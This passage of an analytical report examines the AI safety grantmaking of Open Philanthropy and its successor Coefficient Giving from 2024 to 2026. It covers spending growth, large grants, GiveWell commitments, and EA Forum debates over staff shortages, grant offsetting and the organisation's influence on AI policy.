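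He described a similar problem in AI information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft. Open Philanthropy had recognised early that this mattered, but for several years nobody on the staff was clearly in charge of it.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the team routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer people than it planned for. When it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. Hiring remains difficult partly because some candidates think they could do as much good on an AI company's safety team, where they might earn millions of dollars a year. In its 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving ruled out matching that pay but was considering changes to make its own more competitive.

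### How technical safety spending tripled in 2025

The increase began with a request for proposals that described the research directions the team wanted to fund. When Berger mentioned it in March 2025, the team planned to spend at least $40 million over the next few months, and potentially much more. By the end of the year, technical safety grants had reached $157 million.

Coefficient Giving gave two reasons for the rise. First, the team judged early in 2025 that the field no longer lacked useful lines of research and was mainly short of money and people. An open call suits that situation because researchers propose their own projects, so staff do not have to find each one. Second, the organisation changed how it approved grants under this call so that the team could move faster, and other teams began to consider similar changes. In the letter, Coefficient Giving does not describe the new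 procedure or say how much of the $157 million came through the call.

The figure rose from $46 million to $157 million, a 3.4-fold increase, or 3.1-fold from the original estimate of $50 million. One large grant may account for much of this. Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith. If Coefficient Giving counted this grant under technical safety, the rest of the budget grew about 2.6-fold. That is still a big increase, and unlike the rise in 2017, it does not depend on a single grant.

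On the broader measure, AI commitments grew 2.1 times. Subtracting the technical figures leaves about $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025, an increase of about 60%. Total giving grew by over 50% in the same year. So the other AI work seems to have grown at about the same pace as total giving, and most of the shift towards AI in 2025 seems to have been towards technical research. This assumes that both measures count technical grants in the same way, which Coefficient Giving has not confirmed.

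The shares of total giving show the same pattern. Technical safety rose from about 7% to at most 16%, and the broader AI measure from about 26% to at most 35%. The 2024 shares may look a little high because total giving seems to have dropped that year, from over $750 million to about $640 million. Much of the drop probably came from reduced giving to GiveWell's charities, which received $87 million in 2024. In 2023, just two grants to them, for malaria and vitamin A, totaled $129 million.

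### The much larger sums of 2026

By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure, although the March letter had warned that AI giving might not rise much that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Faster decisions helped again, this time across more of the organisation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

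The grants also became much larger. Most of the organisation's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Some of this money will pay for work in later years. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, $68 million over three. Together these grants add about $138 million to the commitments, but spread evenly they come to about $58 million a year. The 2026 total therefore overstates how much AI safety organisations can spend in 2026, just as the OpenAI grant inflated the figure for 2017.

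Coefficient Giving's funding for global health grew this quickly too. It set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, about as much as it expected to commit to AI. In August it announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which it supplied $212 million and GiveWell the rest.

The billion-dollar AI figure is the total of commitments to particular projects, while the billion-dollar GiveWell figure is a sum set aside for grants that GiveWell has yet to choose. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had made 30 grants, worth about $373 million, from GiveWell's 2026 recommendations.

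This also makes it hard to calculate AI's share of giving in 2026. Smith reported in September that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion, which would put AI's share at about half. But the AI commitments and the full GiveWell allocation would use up that total, leaving nothing for biosecurity, which had already received more than $150 million. Either the $2 billion includes only part of the GiveWell money or the estimate was too low.

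Coefficient Giving described the GiveWell increase in July as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Four months later, it committed another $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). That brings its 2026–2028 commitment to $4.5 billion. Coefficient Giving set no target for AI spending beyond 2026 in its September post. It aims to keep increasing that spending as long as it finds grants worth making, and says staff time is the main limit.

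## How EA Forum readers and outside critics responded

A post's karma on the EA Forum is its upvotes minus its downvotes, with established members' votes counting for more. Many of the site's readers have a stake in Open Philanthropy's plans because they work for organisations it supports.

This dependence is strong in AI safety. A commenter from the research group FAR wrote under the post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that most people's funding came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy handled its power carefully, but still called the situation "not a healthy dynamic".

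### The threads, edition by edition

At least five of the annual reviews have their own Forum post. The counts below come from stored copies of those pages, some of which do not show the score.

| Edition | Karma | Comments | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Not shown | 0 | 25 June 2026 |
| 2020 | Not shown | About 6 | 7 July 2026 |
| 2023 | Not shown | 2 | 9 August 2026 |
| 2024 | 139 | 24 | 28 January 2025 |
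| 2025 | 112 | 3 | 7 January 2026 |

The post for Open Philanthropy's 2019 review received no comments. An unaffiliated reader cross-posted the 2020 review because nobody else had. Most of the discussion there was about the AI Fellowship, which pays for young researchers' studies. A reader named Ryan had long been puzzled by the program and thought its value might depend on how relevant the fellows' research was. A staff member replied that the fellowship was meant to build a community over several years, and offered to explain by phone. The call had not taken place when someone later asked how it had gone.

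Open Philanthropy's 2023 review received two comments, a question about a misplaced footnote and a reply that it had been fixed. One reader commented "This is so epic" on the 2025 review, and another wrote only "I followed you." In 2026, Coefficient Giving linked to Berger's letter in its thread of monthly updates.

It is reasonable to compare the 2024 and 2025 threads because both copies date from about ten months after publication. But 15 of the 24 comments in 2024 were about a dispute over one grant, which that year's review had not mentioned. Without those, the 2024 thread had nine comments and the 2025 thread had three.

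A thread with few comments doesn't show that readers approved or lost interest. Both posts contained only the opening of the review and a link to the rest, and Berger invited feedback by email and on social media. Some readers may also be reluctant to criticise their funder in public. The person who raised the grant dispute withheld the project's name partly to protect its chances of future funding.

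### Was the 2024 plan for AI too cautious?

The main objection on AI came from Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, who disclosed that his focus on AI risk might bias him. He called the plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks potentially "wildly conservative". From a brief look at recent grants, he guessed that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year. Doubling that would mean at most $300 million a year, less than 2% of the more than $20 billion he assumed it could eventually spend.

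Cirstea thought this was hard to reconcile with forecasts of transformative AI. He said the people who had thought most about its timing often expected it in under ten years. At $300 million a year, Open Philanthropy would spend only about 15% of the $20 billion in ten years. He also cited *The Precipice*, which estimates a 17% risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points of that.

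These numbers are a good reason to ask why spending was so low, but they don't show that more spending would have worked. A funder can't tell from AI's share of the total risk how much a grant can reduce it. Cirstea, who dealt with this more briefly, thought there were probably decent ways to spend over $300 million a year, and suggested training new people, independent research and automated safety research.

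Luke Muehlhauser, head of the AI governance and policy team, replied that spending was low mainly because of a lack of staff, and asked readers to encourage people to apply (*All of lukeprog's Comments + Replies*). In *New roles on my team*, the leader of the technical safety team gave a similar account, estimating that technical grants had come to about $25 million in the previous year and could "pretty readily double or more" with more staff. A year later, Berger called the pace too slow and gave a second reason that neither of them had mentioned, disappointing results from earlier grants.

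Ryan Carey answered Muehlhauser that Open Philanthropy could also give away more dollars per hour of staff time. Nobody replied, but Coefficient Giving did this in 2026 by making larger grants and simplifying approvals. By its own broad measure, its AI commitments had already passed Cirstea's $300 million in 2025. So the plan to double looks conservative in hindsight, although some of the projects that absorbed this money did not exist in early 2024.

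### Questions about dividing the money

Vasco Grilo, a regular critic of the organisation's allocation, noted that Berger had discussed the split between the two portfolios but not between people and animals within Global Health and Wellbeing. He estimated that each dollar spent on corporate campaigns for chicken welfare does as much good as 13.6 extra years of healthy human life. This is 680 times Open Philanthropy's bar, even after he applied the organisation's view that the next grant in this field is only about a fifth as cost-effective as the average. The estimate depends heavily on how one weighs a chicken's suffering against a person's health.

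In reply, a member of the communications team referred Grilo to an earlier comment in which Oehlsen had acknowledged the gap Grilo was complaining about. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had shared little of its thinking on this question and had not focused on comparing the two kinds of work directly.

Berger had argued that a fall in assets should mostly affect health grants because their cost-effectiveness clusters near the bar. This claim was central to the argument for shifting money towards catastrophic risks. A reader asked whether staff had estimates for those grants and, if so, would publish them, even with little context. The request was reasonable because readers cannot check the clustering without the estimates, but nobody answered it in the thread.

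Berger had written that Tuna and Moskovitz's input would now affect some decisions that staff would recently have made alone. Someone asked for concrete examples of their influence, but no one answered this question either. Berger did not reply in the thread, and the three staff replies came from colleagues. One reader, however, praised the review as unusually honest, citing Berger's admissions about Wytham Abbey and the slow start on lead.

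### The dispute over a $200,000 grant

The longest discussion began with Berger's statement that Open Philanthropy wanted more funders to work on AI. A reader named Linda had heard that Open Philanthropy promised a grant to an AI safety project, then cut it by exactly the amount the project received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder.

She later corrected the story and apologised. The project had been discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy when it received $200,000 from the other fund. Open Philanthropy then agreed to cover the lower of the project's proposed budgets, minus the $200,000. Open Philanthropy had broken no promise, but someone involved objected that the other fund's $200,000 had in effect gone to Open Philanthropy, which could now spend that sum on its own priorities.

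Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said Open Philanthropy had reduced one of his grants in the same way, which he thought "extremely reasonable". He needed a salary for a fixed period and had no use for more. He also suggested that extra money can sometimes harm a project by making it grow too fast. But he saw that the practice could tempt applicants to hide other funding and discourage smaller funders from supporting anything Open Philanthropy might fund.

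Oliver Habryka, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, described a compromise he uses when two funders of similar size disagree about how much a project should get. Each pays half of the total it considers right, so both affect the result. If one funder thinks a project should get $400,000 and the other thinks $600,000, they pay $200,000 and $300,000, and the project gets $500,000.

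An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that a funder that has agreed to support a project generally shouldn't then offset another funder's money in full, and asked for details of the case. The two examples, one of them anonymous, show that new funders are harder to attract when the largest funder can cancel out their contributions, but they are too few to establish how often such offsetting happened.

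### The 2026 argument about grantmakers

In May 2026, Muehlhauser wrote again about the staff shortage in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The highest-scoring reply, by the blogger Scott Alexander, had 158 karma in a stored copy, compared with 117 for the post.

Alexander pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, to investigate grants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that either this works, and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or grantmaking is too hard for this approach, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop. He also named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use.

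Muehlhauser replied that an organisation may lack money because it wants a wider range of funders, or because Coefficient Giving funded it recently and cannot keep reassessing its needs. He said others were in a queue that staff had no time to work through, and some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar for funding. This last reason weakens Alexander's dilemma, because quick grants can do good and still fall below that bar. But the queue supports his complaint. If good projects lack money only because nobody has time to assess them, a faster and rougher method might be better for them.

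Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether there was a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and 50 worked full-time as grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker. He thought one grantmaker could handle more than that, since many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and many grants were renewals.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought 1,400 was too low and that the ratio was the wrong measure, because much of the job is finding founders and bringing new people into the field. Abramovitch disagreed, replying that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves. They agreed that founders were scarce but disagreed about whether a talented person does more good by looking for founders or by becoming one.

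Another reader asked why Coefficient Giving did not simply investigate grants less thoroughly. Julian Hazell, one of its grantmakers, replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating grants less thoroughly than a year earlier.

### The charge of undue influence on AI policy

The 2024 edition also responded to criticism from outside the effective altruism community. As AI risk entered political debate in 2023, journalists took an interest in Open Philanthropy's role, and some people suggested it had too much influence over the debate. Berger called this curiosity and scepticism understandable.

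In the same review he acknowledged having influence. He credited grantees with contributing to Britain's AI Safety Summit and the US executive order on AI, and he thought policymakers would have acted more slowly without the organisation's earlier work. The disagreement was over whether one private funder should have this much influence.

One of Berger's two answers was that Open Philanthropy supported a range of views, since its grantees and staff "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely catastrophic risks are, what form they might take and how to prevent them. In a footnote, he gave an example from biosecurity. Some grantees had found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while the research institute RAND had reported that current models did not increase the risk.

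This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not require its grantees to reach alarming conclusions. It is weaker evidence against undue influence, because a funder also affects which questions get attention. Both groups in the example were studying catastrophic risk, so their disagreement would do little for a critic who wanted lawmakers to spend more time on biased hiring software, for example.

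A later Forum exchange showed another limit on the range of views. Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly recommended AI policy work on the political right to "several funders". A reader named Jason asked whether the absence of Good Ventures from this statement was significant. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though he added that the boundaries were fuzzy and that other donors were willing to fund such work. Habryka thought the original statement would have given most readers the wrong impression. Berger later announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of these proposals, case by case. The episode is also the kind of example that the reader in the 2024 thread had requested, since the main donor's preferences had limited what it would fund.

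Outsiders have little published reasoning to judge such choices by. In a Forum post asking for longer explanations of large grants, Grilo (2024) looked at the largest grant in each of 30 focus areas. The grants averaged $14.2 million, and for 23 of them the main text of the public explanation was a single paragraph.

Berger also answered that he wanted more organisations and funders to get involved and was working to help them. This addresses the charge more directly, and money from other donors has since grown to over $200 million a year. But many of these donors take advice from the same staff. Muehlhauser wrote in 2026 that his organisation was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, so new donors can increase its influence as well as dilute it. Funders who get their advice elsewhere would do more to address the criticism. Coefficient Giving has welcomed two independent sources of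 advice for donors, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.
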